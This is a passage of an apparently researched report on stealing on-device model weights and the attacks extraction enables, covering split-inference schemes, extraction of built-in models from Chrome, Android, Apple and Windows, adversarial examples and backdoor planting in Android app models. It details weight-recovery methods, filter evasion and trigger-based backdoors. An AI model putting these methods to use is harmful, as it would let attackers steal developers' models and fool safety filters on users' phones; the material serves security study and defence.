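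This does not restore full protection. The first two stages of Collapse compare masked versions only with one another, so they could still remove a low-rank mask. Only the order and scale of the columns and a few altered entries would stay hidden. For a 768-by-768 matrix without a sparse mask, the attacker would be missing one column ordering and 768 scaling factors, rather than 589,824 weights. Collapse did not test whether an attacker could recover the remaining information without a public model.

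Saini and colleagues needed no public model to attack a design based on TransLinkGuard. In that design, the secure hardware adds random noise to the data before shuffling it and sending it to the accelerator, so that an observer cannot follow the shuffle. The secure hardware later has to subtract the effect of the noise, which raises the same problem as a dense mask. With fresh noise every time, Llama 3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. A faster version, which prepares a small table of noise patterns (for example, ten) and mixes them in new proportions each time, took 3.61 seconds.

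The shortcut breaks the protection because every mixture of the ten patterns lies in the same ten directions. An attacker who sends zeros through the secure hardware about a dozen times sees the noise by itself and can then filter it out of everything else. By sending inputs with a single non-zero entry, the attacker learns where each entry ends up, which reveals the shuffle and then the weights. Recovering one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A larger table does not help much, since 128 MB of secure memory holds at most 56 patterns per layer.

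These attacks ran on simulations of the published design, not on a commercial product. They also require the attacker to choose the data that enters the secure hardware during a calculation. Someone who controls the accelerator can do that unless the secure hardware checks the data.

Keeping the base private also helps only until someone extracts it. Developers often build several specialised models, and later versions, from the same base. If one of them leaks, an attacker can use it as the reference for the others, even if the developer has since changed every mask.

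## Keeping part of the model on a server

With the protections described so far, every weight reaches the device, even if some arrive encrypted or masked. A developer can instead keep some of the weights on a server, so that someone who takes the device apart finds only part of the model. Each time the device produces a token, it runs its share of the model and contacts the server to run the rest.

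In a withholding split, the device never receives some of the weights in any form. *LoREnc* sends its protected weights to the device encrypted and keeps the keys in the device's secure hardware, so it is not a withholding split. Apple's practice of passing harder requests to its servers is not one either, because it uses two complete models.

Many systems split a model for reasons other than protecting its weights. In split learning, as *DynSL* (2026) describes it, a device with little memory trains a model's first layers while a server trains the rest. The device may still receive the whole model later, as in *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which lets the client obtain all the parts after training and run them locally. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on the user's computer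 and runs the other 28 in the cloud, so that the user's text never leaves the computer. Anyone can download Mistral 7B, so this split does not keep any weights secret.

*What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines a proprietary model whose first blocks run on the user's device and whose remaining blocks run on a server. It focuses on what the server can learn about the user's text, but this is still a withholding split because the device never receives the server's blocks.

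### What the missing part has to do

The part of the model on the device must perform poorly by itself, and relearning the missing part must take a lot of resources. The server must also do little computation and exchange little data with the device for each token, or the developer might as well run the whole model on the server.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the server keeps a model's last four layers. The device sends it one list of 4,096 numbers per token, which is only 8 KB at 16 bits each. But whoever holds the device can read the exact inputs to the missing layers and see the outputs, which are good training data for a replacement. *UnSplit* (2021) describes a similar attack in the opposite direction, in which a server reconstructs the client's layers from the values the client sends during training.

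### Splitting a matrix by singular values

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, a proposal mostly from Microsoft researchers, divide individual matrices between the device and the server. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input points in one direction, *v*, multiplies that by a singular value, σ, and produces an output in another direction, *u*. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The server keeps the components with the largest singular values, and the device gets the sum of the others.

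Take a small matrix with singular values 10 and 1, with a semicolon between its rows:

(5.5, 4.5; 4.5, 5.5) = (5, 5; 5, 5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. For this matrix, it is 100 + 1 = 101. The server keeps the larger component, which accounts for about 99% of that total. For the input (3, 1), the server calculates (20, 20) and the device calculates (1, −1). These add up to the correct result, (21, 19), which the device's share alone is too far from to be useful.

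The server also does little computation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 50 hidden components, it performs 409,600 multiplications per token, 2.4% of the device's 16.8 million.

But the small matrix is easy to repair. The missing component must be at right angles to the one on the device, so it has the form (*c*, *c*; *c*, *c*), and one input with its correct output is enough to work out that *c* is 5. Refael and colleagues show that hiding only the largest component is unsafe for any matrix.

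Hiding more components helps less than one might expect from the 409,600 numbers stored on the server. If the device stores its share of a square matrix exactly, whoever holds the device can calculate the 50 input directions and 50 output directions that the share does not use. The missing part only connects these input directions to these output directions, so 50 × 50 = 2,500 numbers describe it completely. Rounding the device's share would make the calculated directions less accurate, and a matrix that is not square would leave more numbers to find.

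### How badly the exposed part performs

Refael and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components from a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

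This meets the condition that the device's share should perform poorly, but it does not show that the share is hard to repair. The device's share of the small matrix was also useless, yet only one number was needed to restore it.

The researchers also tried to repair Phi-2 by training an adapter for ten passes on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. This failed when the device held 92% to 97.5% of the model. Repair became easier when the device held more. However, this attacker trained on public data rather than the complete model's answers, and used a general type of adapter that does not exploit the unused directions.

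### Hiding the values that cross the network

The device and the server have to exchange values for every split matrix. As with TEESlice, a holder who recorded enough of the true inputs and outputs could solve linear equations for the weights, so SLIP masks the data. If the device's share is *W*ᴰ and the input is *a*, the server adds a random vector *r* and sends *a* + *r*. The device returns *W*ᴰ(*a* + *r*), and the server subtracts *W*ᴰ*r*, which it calculated in advance.

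Each random vector is safe to use only once, and calculating *W*ᴰ*r* takes as much arithmetic as the device's own multiplication. In SLIP's timing example, which splits 70 of 224 matrices, the server would have to do about 31% of the model's arithmetic beforehand to make fresh masks. The paper reports that only 1.5% of operations remain on the server, but this assumes the server builds its masks from 50 sampled noise vectors. SLIP's proof requires fresh random numbers, so it does not cover masks built this way. Saini and colleagues broke a secure-hardware design that mixed a small set of noise patterns in a similar way.

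Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, give a fuller proof that the device's holder learns only the input, the final output and the device's own share from the exchange, provided the device follows the rules and the masks are fresh. The paper also covers devices that return false results. The server prepares a secret random test for each layer, which a false result passes with probability 1/*p*, where *p* is the large prime at which the arithmetic wraps around. With 224 layers and a prime of about 2 billion, the chance of accepting a wrong final answer is roughly one in nine million.

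That proof applies to a network where the server takes part in every layer. The 2024 version splits only some layers, and the server sends an unmasked result whenever the next layer is entirely on the device. If a single split matrix sat between two layers that were entirely on the device, whoever holds the device would know the matrix's input and output and could solve for its weights. A run of consecutive split layers is harder to solve, but the holder still sees more than the model's final answers.

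Both papers also assume that the split is "safe", meaning that anyone who can copy the model using the device's share and queries could copy it about as well using queries alone. Each attack must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This requirement is weak because it does not compare the two running times. A split could be safe in this sense even if the device's share reduced the cost of copying the model from $10 million to $10,000. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that all language models have a safe split.

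### Relearning the missing part from queries

In the main attack, the attacker puts a trainable replacement where the missing part belongs, sends questions to the complete model, and adjusts the replacement until the answers match, all without needing to break the masks. The resulting surrogate model contains most of the developer's original weights, possibly more than 90%, so the attacker has less to train than an ordinary imitator, who has to train a whole model.

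Refael and colleagues acknowledge that SLIP does not prevent copying through queries, and they know of no rigorous defence. Every token requires the server, so the developer can still slow the copying by counting requests, limiting them and looking for unusual patterns. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, small changes to the output and restricted access among the defences available to online services. How well these defences work depends on how many queries the attacker needs, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that for SLIP using the complete model's own answers.

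Keeping the largest components of the weight matrices on a server protects much less if the developer fine-tuned a public model, because those components should closely resemble the public model's. An attacker can download the public model and use its components in place of the missing ones. The developer would do better to withhold what fine-tuning added, for example an adapter. The attacker would then still have a working general model, but would have to train it again for the specialised task.

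### A product that withholds weights

No phone app or operating system seems to use a split to protect its weights, and SLIP is a research proposal. The closest commercial example is a feature of Concrete ML, a software library from the encryption company Zama. The feature is meant for businesses that run a model on their own machines to keep confidential documents out of the cloud.

According to Zama's *Hybrid Large Language Models to Improve On Premise Deployments with Concrete ML*, the developer chooses which layers to keep on the server and sets their weights to zero in the customer's copy. The server runs those layers on homomorphically encrypted inputs without decrypting them, so the customer's data stays private, and the customer never receives the weights of those layers.

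Zama tested this on phi-1.5, a small language model from 2023, and withheld one attention layer containing about 1% of the weights. Each token took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the complete model on the same machine. For each token, the customer's machine sent 20 MB of encrypted data and received 60 MB. Zama expected graphics processors and better compression to reduce the delay.

The encryption hides the customer's data from the server, but the customer has to decrypt the layer's results and can therefore see them. The withheld layers are linear, according to Zama's *Releasing Concrete ML v1.2.0*, so the equations that break an unmasked version of SLIP apply here too. The layer in the test takes 2,048 numbers as input, so about 2,048 tokens, or somewhat more because of rounding errors, could be enough to solve for its weights. About eight ordinary answers contain that many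 tokens, which is too few for a usage limit to stop the attack. Zama's *Hybrid models*, part of the library's documentation, warns developers to choose the withheld parts carefully because attackers can copy models through queries.

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs all the linear layers on the server and only the non-linear steps on the client. The client then holds few or no weights, so the design is closer to a private cloud service than to an on-device model.

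### What the connection costs

SLIP's estimated delay is 222 milliseconds (ms): 150 ms for the device's arithmetic, 71 ms for the network and less than 1 ms for the server. The estimate comes from a simplified calculation, not a working system. It assumes a network delay of 35 ms in each direction, so 71 ms is only enough time to send one list of 4,096 numbers each way.

The example has 70 split matrices, and each needs its own exchange. One after another, these exchanges would take about 5 seconds per token, so an answer of 270 tokens would take more than 22 minutes. The device and the server would exchange about 2.3 MB per token, or 620 MB for that answer, nearly as much as the 0.75 GB model described at the start. Matrices that use the same input could share an exchange, which would reduce the delay but not bring it close to 71 ms. The fully proven protocol, with all 224 layers split,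 would need about 16 seconds per token on the same network.

A nearby server would be much faster. With a delay of 1 ms in each direction, the 70 exchanges would take about a quarter of a second. But if the server is in the customer's building, the customer can physically reach the withheld weights, and the developer again has to rely on secure hardware. Refael and colleagues suggest using their method sparingly when users need immediate responses, and more heavily for jobs such as summarizing or indexing documents, where delay matters less.

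The need for a connection also prevents offline use, which is a main reason for putting a model on a device. Saini and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and robots cannot depend on a remote server, because they need immediate responses at all times. SLIP also gives up some privacy, because the server receives the user's input unencrypted. Zama's design avoids that, but in its test each token took 50 times as long.

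Running the whole model on the server may be simpler. RAND's estimate, cited earlier, was that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If a developer's own costs are similar, splitting the model can save at most that much. But the split in SLIP's example would move about 2.3 GB over the network for the same thousand tokens. A split makes more sense if the customer already has the hardware, the network is fast and the server handles only a few exchanges per token.

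### Metering and revocation

Keeping part of the model on a server lets the developer control the model's use after delivery. The server can count tokens for billing, check that a customer is following the licence, and refuse requests from a stolen device. This revocation is stronger than what Core ML's key service offers, because the device cannot produce another correct token once the server stops answering. However, honest customers' copies also stop working if the server fails or the developer closes the service.

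Revocation does not affect a replacement that the holder has already trained. The developer can retrain the model and withhold different weights, but the replacement for the old version will keep working without the server.

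## Extraction of built-in models from browsers and operating systems

Google, Apple and Microsoft now build language models into browsers and operating systems, so websites and apps can use one without supplying their own. These models work offline, which rules out keeping part of them on a server. Apple and Microsoft control the operating system around their models, as Google does on Android, but Chrome is an ordinary program on Windows and macOS.

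### Four degrees of exposure

A copied model file may be useless to the person who has it, or it may be a working model that they can adapt to their own purposes. A built-in model is:

- findable if someone who controls the device can identify the file that contains the weights;
- readable if that person can also work out the architecture and the value of each weight;
- portable if a copy gives the same answers in software other than the product it came with;
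- retrainable if someone can continue training the copy on their own data and get a working model.

Someone who copies a readable weight file has extracted the weights, even if they never get the model to run. Any website can send questions to Chrome's built-in model, but this does not let the website copy the model to another device.

Retraining usually requires a conversion first. Developers often quantize built-in models, while training software needs decimals that it can adjust in tiny steps. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, give the usual formula for getting back an approximate weight *w* from the stored whole number *q*:

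*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*)

Here *s* is the step size and *z* is the integer that represents zero. If *s* is 0.01 and *z* is 10, a stored 60 represents 0.5. The original weight could have been anywhere from 0.495 to 0.505, and the conversion cannot recover its exact value. But the product also runs on the rounded weights, so the thief's copy should work about as well as the one on the device.

### Gemini Nano in a Chrome test version

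Google has offered Gemini Nano, its small language model for phones and computers, in Chrome since 2024. That year, users copied the model from Chrome Canary, a test version of the browser, and posted it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The page, titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, lists the format as TensorFlow Lite and includes instructions for running the model with MediaPipe, a Google library for running models in apps and web pages. oongaboongahacker's listing, *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*, gives the file size as 1.78 GB, enough for about 3.6 billion weights at 4 bits each.

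Although the instructions on Hugging Face opened the model in Chrome, the copy was portable because MediaPipe ran it in an ordinary web page, without Chrome's built-in model system. A discussion titled *Oh man*, started by BoscoTheDog, also links to an experiment with the model in Brave, another company's browser. The copy still depended on Google's library, which anyone can download.

Chrome's model came with an adapter whose purpose the users did not understand. The person who posted a second copy on Hugging Face first thought the file was a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, and suggested trying the adapter to make the model more coherent. They then noticed that the model had some instruction training and no longer knew what the adapter was for. In BoscoTheDog's discussion, another user guessed that the adapter might stop the model from producing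 images.

Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) offers a more ordinary explanation. Some Chrome functions, such as proofreading, use an adapter that specialises the base model for the task. The 2024 adapter probably did something similar, although the documentation does not cover the test version. Someone who copied only the base file would have a working general model without these specialised functions.

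Users had much less success making the model retrainable. One wrote a program to convert the weights to 32-bit decimals, which took more than two hours and ran out of memory. At 32 bits, 3.6 billion weights take about 14 GB, so even the 16 GB machine the user tried next had little memory to spare. Others put the weights into the architecture of Gemma, Google's open model family. They eventually reported that one set of converted files was broken and another did not work, and concluded that existing software would have to support Gemini Nano's own architecture.

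The attempt failed because the users lacked suitable software, which a skilled engineer might have written. They did not report any encryption blocking them.

The first Hugging Face page was still online in mid-November 2025, with no removal notice. Google may have privately asked for the page to be removed, with no visible result. The uploader claimed no rights to the weights and linked to Google's usage policy instead of a licence. Hugging Face did not track downloads of the model, so the page does not show how many people have it.

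### The Chrome file of 2026

The file drew much wider attention in May 2026, when Chrome users found several gigabytes of unexplained data on their computers. Some people online suspected a virus or spyware, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Google told the website that the file was Gemini Nano, which Chrome uses to detect scams and makes available to web developers. In February, Google had begun adding a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads, but the website's reporter could not yet find the setting in Chrome on a Mac.

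Android Authority reported that Chrome downloads the file by default, while Google says Chrome downloads it on demand. Both can be accurate, because the download usually starts when a website or browser function first uses the model, so one website can trigger it for a user who has never chosen an AI feature. In a new user profile, scam detection can also trigger it. The download continues if the user closes the tab, and resumes if the user restarts the browser within 30 days.

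This dispute was about whether Google should put a large file on someone's computer without their consent. Extraction raises the opposite conflict, because the user wants to keep or copy weights that Google wants to control. The new setting helps users who do not want the file, but it does not protect the weights, since anyone can copy the file before removing the model.

According to Google's documentation, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a version of the model to suit it, for example one with 4 billion weights for a fast machine and 2 billion for a slower one. Someone who wants the better model therefore needs suitable hardware or access to another person's copy. Every update replaces the whole model, so anyone collecting the weights gets a complete new set each time.

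Chrome deletes the model if disk space runs low, even while a website is using it. It also deletes the model if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the computer or user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for keeping it. Deletion does not affect copies that someone has already made. Updates to the base model require new adapters, but an old base file and its old adapter should continue to work together.

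Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested how well Chrome protects its built-in model from someone who already controls the user's account. They mainly study an intruder who uses the model on a victim's computer to search the victim's files. They report that the model takes up 2 to 4 GB and that Chrome made it available to websites in version 148. Chrome requires a click before it first downloads the model to a profile, but they bypassed this by copying the model and a settings file from another profile. The model then worked immediately, whereas copying it without the settings file did not get past the check.

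The result shows that Chrome did not tie the model to one user profile. The researchers ran all their tests on a single laptop and always used Chrome, so they did not establish whether the copy would work on another computer or without the browser. On Windows, they also observed about 3 GB of weights moving into the graphics processor's memory, which is outside the computer's secure area.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the newer file still runs in MediaPipe or can be converted for training. The 2024 result makes both more plausible, but Google has since added image input to the model and may have changed the format.

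### An image model in an Android service

SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024, scans images for nudity and other sensitive content. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and warn the recipient. Guyomard and colleagues of the French company Skyld AI examined the service on a Pixel 6 with Android 15.

They found its model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded, and recognised the TensorFlow Lite format from a short label near the start of the file. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs four scores. The researchers converted it to PyTorch, a common framework for training models, and used the formula given earlier to turn the model's 8-bit whole numbers into decimals. They noticed no significant difference between the original and converted models.

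An attacker can therefore find the SafetyCore model, read it and run it elsewhere. They could probably retrain it too, because the converted version lets software calculate how to change the weights to get a desired result. The researchers used the same kind of calculation to change images, but did not retrain the model.

The same tools are harder to use on Gemini Nano. SafetyCore's model uses standard layers that existing software can convert, but the users on Hugging Face had to guess parts of Gemini Nano's architecture. On phones, Gemini Nano runs in a different Android service, AICore, and no one seems to have published an extraction from that service.

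### Apple's small built-in models

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of small models that sort text messages, predict when a battery will finish charging or rank a user's contacts. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles, including many copies of the same model for different devices. More than half came from system images that Apple distributes to the public, so they can be copied without access to anyone's phone.

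The researchers classified 368 of the 1,137 items as containing readable weights, and their software recognised no encryption in the other 769. Apple does not seem to use its own Core ML encryption for these models.

The figure of 368 is rough. For most weight files, the software read up to 4,096 numbers from a sample and accepted the file if at least 95% of them were ordinary numbers within a very broad range. A long run of zeros passes this test. Of the 281 files that passed, 43 did so only because of samples in which every number was the same, and these 43 files made up 52% of the data by size. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because the software may have missed readable weights outside its samples, but the test is so loose that the figure could also be too high.

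Running the models is stronger evidence. Agyemang and colleagues tried to convert 855 compiled bundles for use with Apple's public desktop tools, and 155 then loaded and produced results. All but 11 of the other 700 failed because they lacked the program description that the method relies on. They did not check whether the converted models gave exactly the same answers as on a phone.

The filter for text messages in American English can be read but not fully ported. The researchers could load its network, which takes a grid of numbers as input, but they never found the component that turns a message into that grid. They ran the original weights with a substitute they devised for that component, so their results may not match those on an iPhone.

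Three kinds of model in the collection, 11 copies in total, have a setting that lets Apple's software retrain them on the device. The study does not report retraining any of them off the device. The earlier extraction of Apple's image-matching network NeuralHash, in 2021, is better known for the attacks that followed.

### Apple's language model and its safety files

None of these results concern Apple's language model, which has about 3 billion weights. The weight files that Agyemang and colleagues counted total about 0.8 GB, only slightly more than that model alone would need at 2 bits per weight.

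The language model is easy to find on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) lists 27 disk images that macOS 26.2 loads for AI features. One is named as the base model, with 3 billion weights. Others are named after single tasks, such as summarising text or replying to an email, and may contain adapters. The company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reports that the AI disk images loaded by an earlier version of macOS took up 7.2 GB.

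Apple seals these disk images cryptographically, which lets macOS check that nobody has altered the contents but does not by itself prevent anyone from reading them. The names and seals do not show whether Apple also encrypts the weights inside.

The best available statement on access to the weights of Apple's built-in model comes from RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, an article by security researchers about manipulating the model through its input. As far as the researchers knew, users and apps could not reach the unencrypted weights. Apple reviewed the article before publication, which makes a glaring error less likely. But the researchers studied the model's answers and did not describe any attempt to extract the weights.

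In July 2025, a developer published decrypted copies of safety override files that Apple supplies with its generative models. The files contain rules about the text the models handle. A commenter called trebligdivad noticed that one file combined many rules for avoiding the subject of death with others for capitalising Apple's brands correctly. Apple therefore controlled the models partly with explicit lists, which it used for both safety and house style.

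An outsider decrypted some of the files that Apple had encrypted around the model, but the files contain no weights, so this was not extraction of the model. It is only weak evidence about the security of the weights, which Apple may protect differently. The lists are useful to someone who wants to avoid the rules because they show which terms Apple looks for. Someone with a portable copy of the model would not need them, since the copy would run without Apple's filters.

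No public account seems to show anyone recovering the base model's weights from a device and running them elsewhere. Apple's developer framework allows a limited kind of retraining through adapters. Training an adapter involves running the base model and calculating how changes to the adapter would affect its answers, so whoever does the training needs the base weights in a form that allows both. If Apple supplies those weights under licence for use on a developer's own computer, the developer has the same opportunity to copy them as any other holder.

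Apple's third generation of models makes older findings less useful. It includes two models for devices, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple distilled from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Both were still in beta in June 2026. One has 20 billion weights and runs from the iPhone's flash storage, TNW's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* reports, so much less of it has to be in working memory. An attacker who copied the memory once would probably get only part of the model, and would have to collect the rest over many prompts or read it from storage. No one appears to have published an extraction of either model, but outsiders have had little time to try.

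### Microsoft's models in Windows and Edge

Windows includes Phi Silica, a language model that apps can run on the computer's neural processor. Microsoft describes it as derived from Phi-3.5-mini, which it has published openly. Microsoft first intended Phi Silica only for Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with fast neural processors, but has since extended it to other machines. Fleshman and Lucas report that Microsoft is also adding a Phi model to its Edge browser, with functions like those in Chrome.

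Strathweb's *Using Phi Silica in Windows App SDK on a Copilot Plus PC* (2025) describes Phi Silica as based on ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models in the open ONNX format. This gives an attacker a good idea of what to look for, but does not show that the stored file is an ordinary, unencrypted ONNX file. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* lists support for adapters in a test release, so developers can specialise the model without obtaining its weights from Windows.

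No one seems to have published an extraction of Phi Silica or of the model in Edge. One possible reason is that most people who want a small Phi model to modify can download Phi-3.5-mini, a related open model. Phi-3.5-mini would also help someone trying to extract Phi Silica, since they could start from an architecture they already know.

### What the companies did

In the table, "not reported" means that there seems to be no public account of anyone succeeding.

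| Model | Findable | Readable | Portable | Retrainable | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome, 2024 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with MediaPipe | Attempts failed | No visible removal request |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome, 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A setting to remove the model, aimed at users |
| SafetyCore image model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not known |
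| Apple's small models | Yes | Many of them | Some of them | Three kinds, by Apple's own software | None on the weights |
| Apple's language model, 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Through adapters | None known |
| Apple's device models, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None known |
| Phi models in Windows and Edge | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Adapters, in a Windows test release | None known |

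The lack of reported extractions does not prove that the models are protected. A company that extracts a rival's model has good reason to keep quiet, and hobbyists may not bother if a similar open model exists. A serious attempt by skilled people with full control of the device would provide better evidence, as would a detailed account from the developer of where the keys and decrypted weights are held. Neither seems to exist for the language models in the table.

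There is also no public sign that any of the three companies strengthened its encryption because of an extraction. Google's clearest response was to a report on a different issue. Fleshman and Lucas told Google how to bypass the click that Chrome requires before downloading the model, and Google marked the report "Won't Fix". This fits Chrome's security policy, under which the browser is not meant to stop someone who can already run programs from the user's account.

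Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, about a model that crashed any program loading it, internal labels left in the files, and an internal storage address. Apple declined all three because the issues did not cross a security boundary. The researchers did not report that the weights were readable, so the refusals are not direct evidence of how Apple views readable weights.

Both companies' rules are mainly meant to protect a device's user from other people. Someone who copies a model from their own computer harms the developer but doesn't put any user at risk. Reports of extraction may therefore fall outside the programs that usually get security flaws fixed, unless a company decides to protect its weights for commercial reasons.

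## What an attacker can do with an extracted model

An extracted model can help an attacker harm other people who use the same product. Extraction gives the attacker white-box access, which means they can read the model's weights and internal values as well as its answers. They can then calculate how to mislead the model, practise attacks in private, and change the model and pass it on.

The evidence for such attacks has three grades. In a laboratory result, researchers test the attack on a copy of a model, or on a product that they run or modify on their own machines. In a live-product result, the attack changes what an unmodified product does in ordinary use. In a recorded crime, someone has used the attack against a victim. Nearly all the published evidence is from the laboratory.

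### What the weights add to asking questions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. To find that change, an attacker wants the gradient, which shows how much the model's score rises or falls when each number in the input changes a little.

Suppose a model calculates the score 3*a* − 2*b* from two pixel values and reports a stop sign if the score is positive. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the score is 1. The gradient is (3, −2), so the attacker lowers *a* and raises *b* by 0.25 each. The score becomes 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 1.25 = −0.25, and the model misses the sign. Raising both by 0.25 would have increased the score to 1.25.

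A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each number would affect the model's score. One calculation covers all the numbers and takes only a few times as long as running the model. If the attacker sees only the scores, testing the numbers one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries, though the attacker could estimate the gradient from fewer queries and accept errors.

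An attacker who extracts the weights can't immediately calculate gradients, because phone software such as TensorFlow Lite only runs models and doesn't support gradient calculation. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to convert 244 models from Google Play apps to a format that does. Existing tools converted 16 of them, and the team's own tool converted 226.

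The team then tested nine image models, some from apps and some from a public collection. They compared attacks that used the converted model's gradients with attacks that used a similar public model that had been trained further for the same task. The table shows the average share of images that fooled the original phone model with one of the two attack methods tested.

| Size of the permitted change | Gradients of the converted model | Gradients of a similar model |
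|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 17% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. With the smallest changes to the images, attacks using the converted model's gradients succeeded on 89% of images for one model but on less than 3% for four others. The gradients helped most when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. With the largest changes, such attacks succeeded 72% to almost 100% of the time, compared with at most 11% using the similar model.

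### Deceiving the models in Android apps

An earlier experiment became known for deceiving all ten apps it tested. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found 85 different TensorFlow Lite models in Google Play apps, not counting 182 identical copies of Google's own. Of these, 43 had a structure very similar to a public model's. The researchers chose ten of those 43, including models that identified plants, actors and skin cancers, and collected ten images for each. They altered the images with 11 attack methods and counted an attack as successful only if people could not see the change.

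Each of the ten apps' models misjudged at least one image under at least one method. On average, 23% of the attempts worked, with success rates ranging from 4% for a model that recognised spoiled fruit to 57% for the skin-cancer model.

In these attacks, the researchers used the extracted weights to identify the public model the developer had started from, then calculated the changes using that model's gradients instead of the app's. When they used a randomly chosen public model, only 7% of attempts worked. The attack succeeded more often when the app's model was closer to the public model it was based on, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models.

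Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) covered many more models in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*. They searched 62,583 apps and found 245 distinct models. They made 116 of these, or 47%, give wrong results by changing each colour value in an image by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The true share of vulnerable models may be higher, because the team attacked only models that process images, and the 245 seem to include some for sound and text.

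Ready-made attack tools worked on only 16 of the 245. For most of the others, the researchers first had to study the app's code to learn how it prepared its inputs and what the outputs meant. An attacker who has only the model file may therefore have a lot of work left.

One successful attack can affect several products. Deng and colleagues found the same filter for sexual images in 19 social and video apps, one of which had more than 10 million installations. They altered a photo of a dog so that the model classified it as sexual content. An attacker could also try to alter a sexual image so that it gets past the filter on someone else's phone.

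### The same attacks without the weights

Many of these attacks also work for someone who sees only the model's answers, but having the weights more than doubled the attacker's chances of success in one study. Deng and colleagues extracted 204 of the 245 models and tried both kinds of attack on them. The best method using gradients from the extracted model deceived 86 models, and the best method that relied only on answers deceived 36.

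The researchers could not extract the other 41 models, but they could run them inside their apps, and they still fooled 13. One of the 13 classified traffic lights for Nexar, a dash-cam app with about a million downloads. The researchers sent it 50,000 queries, trained an imitation model on the outputs, and used the imitation's gradients to alter ten images. Eight of them also fooled Nexar's model.

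That attack required the app but not the model's weights. Someone who owns the phone can query the model 50,000 times without the developer noticing, which would be much harder if the model ran on a server. Encrypting an on-device model prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, but the attacker can still test attacks on it privately.

The Nexar result comes close to showing an attack on a live product, since the app's own model gave the wrong answers. But the researchers fed the images directly into the app's software and did not show that the model would make the same mistakes with images from a camera in a moving car.

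### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. To plant one, an attacker has to change the model, which they can't do by asking it questions.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added a backdoor without retraining the original model. They attached a small network that looks for the trigger and a switch that selects the answer. If *d* is 1 when the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise, the altered model's output is

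*d* × (the attacker's answer) + (1 − *d*) × (the original answer)

The detector has only 30,625 weights, and attackers can train it before seeing the target model. In tests on five well-known image models, it added less than 2 milliseconds to each answer and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The paper gives the backdoor's success rate as 93.5%, but this is the detector's accuracy on all test photos, including those without a trigger. The detector detected the trigger in 89.3% of photos with a printed warning symbol, 73.2% of those with a face mask, and 58.1% of those with a handwritten sign.

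The researchers then tried to replace the models in 116 Android apps. Of these, 54 worked normally after the replacement, 34 detected the altered package and would not run, and 28 failed because the team's tool could not handle their models. Some of the 54 were small demonstrations, but 21 had more than 100,000 downloads, and several handled payments or banking. One app for blind people identified a 20-euro note with the trigger on it as 500 Hungarian forints.

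Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, argue that DeepPayload's additions to the model's structure and its trigger in the image are both easy to see. Their method leaves the structure unchanged. They rebuild the extracted model in a trainable form, collect images that suit its categories, and retrain it to respond to a faint pattern. A separate network hides a different version of this pattern in each image.

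Researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and chose 11 whose purpose and categories they understood. These included models for traffic signs, banknotes, eye diseases and pneumonia.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2% | Not applicable |
| With DeepPayload | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Retrained with a plain white square as trigger | 90.8% | 95.3% |
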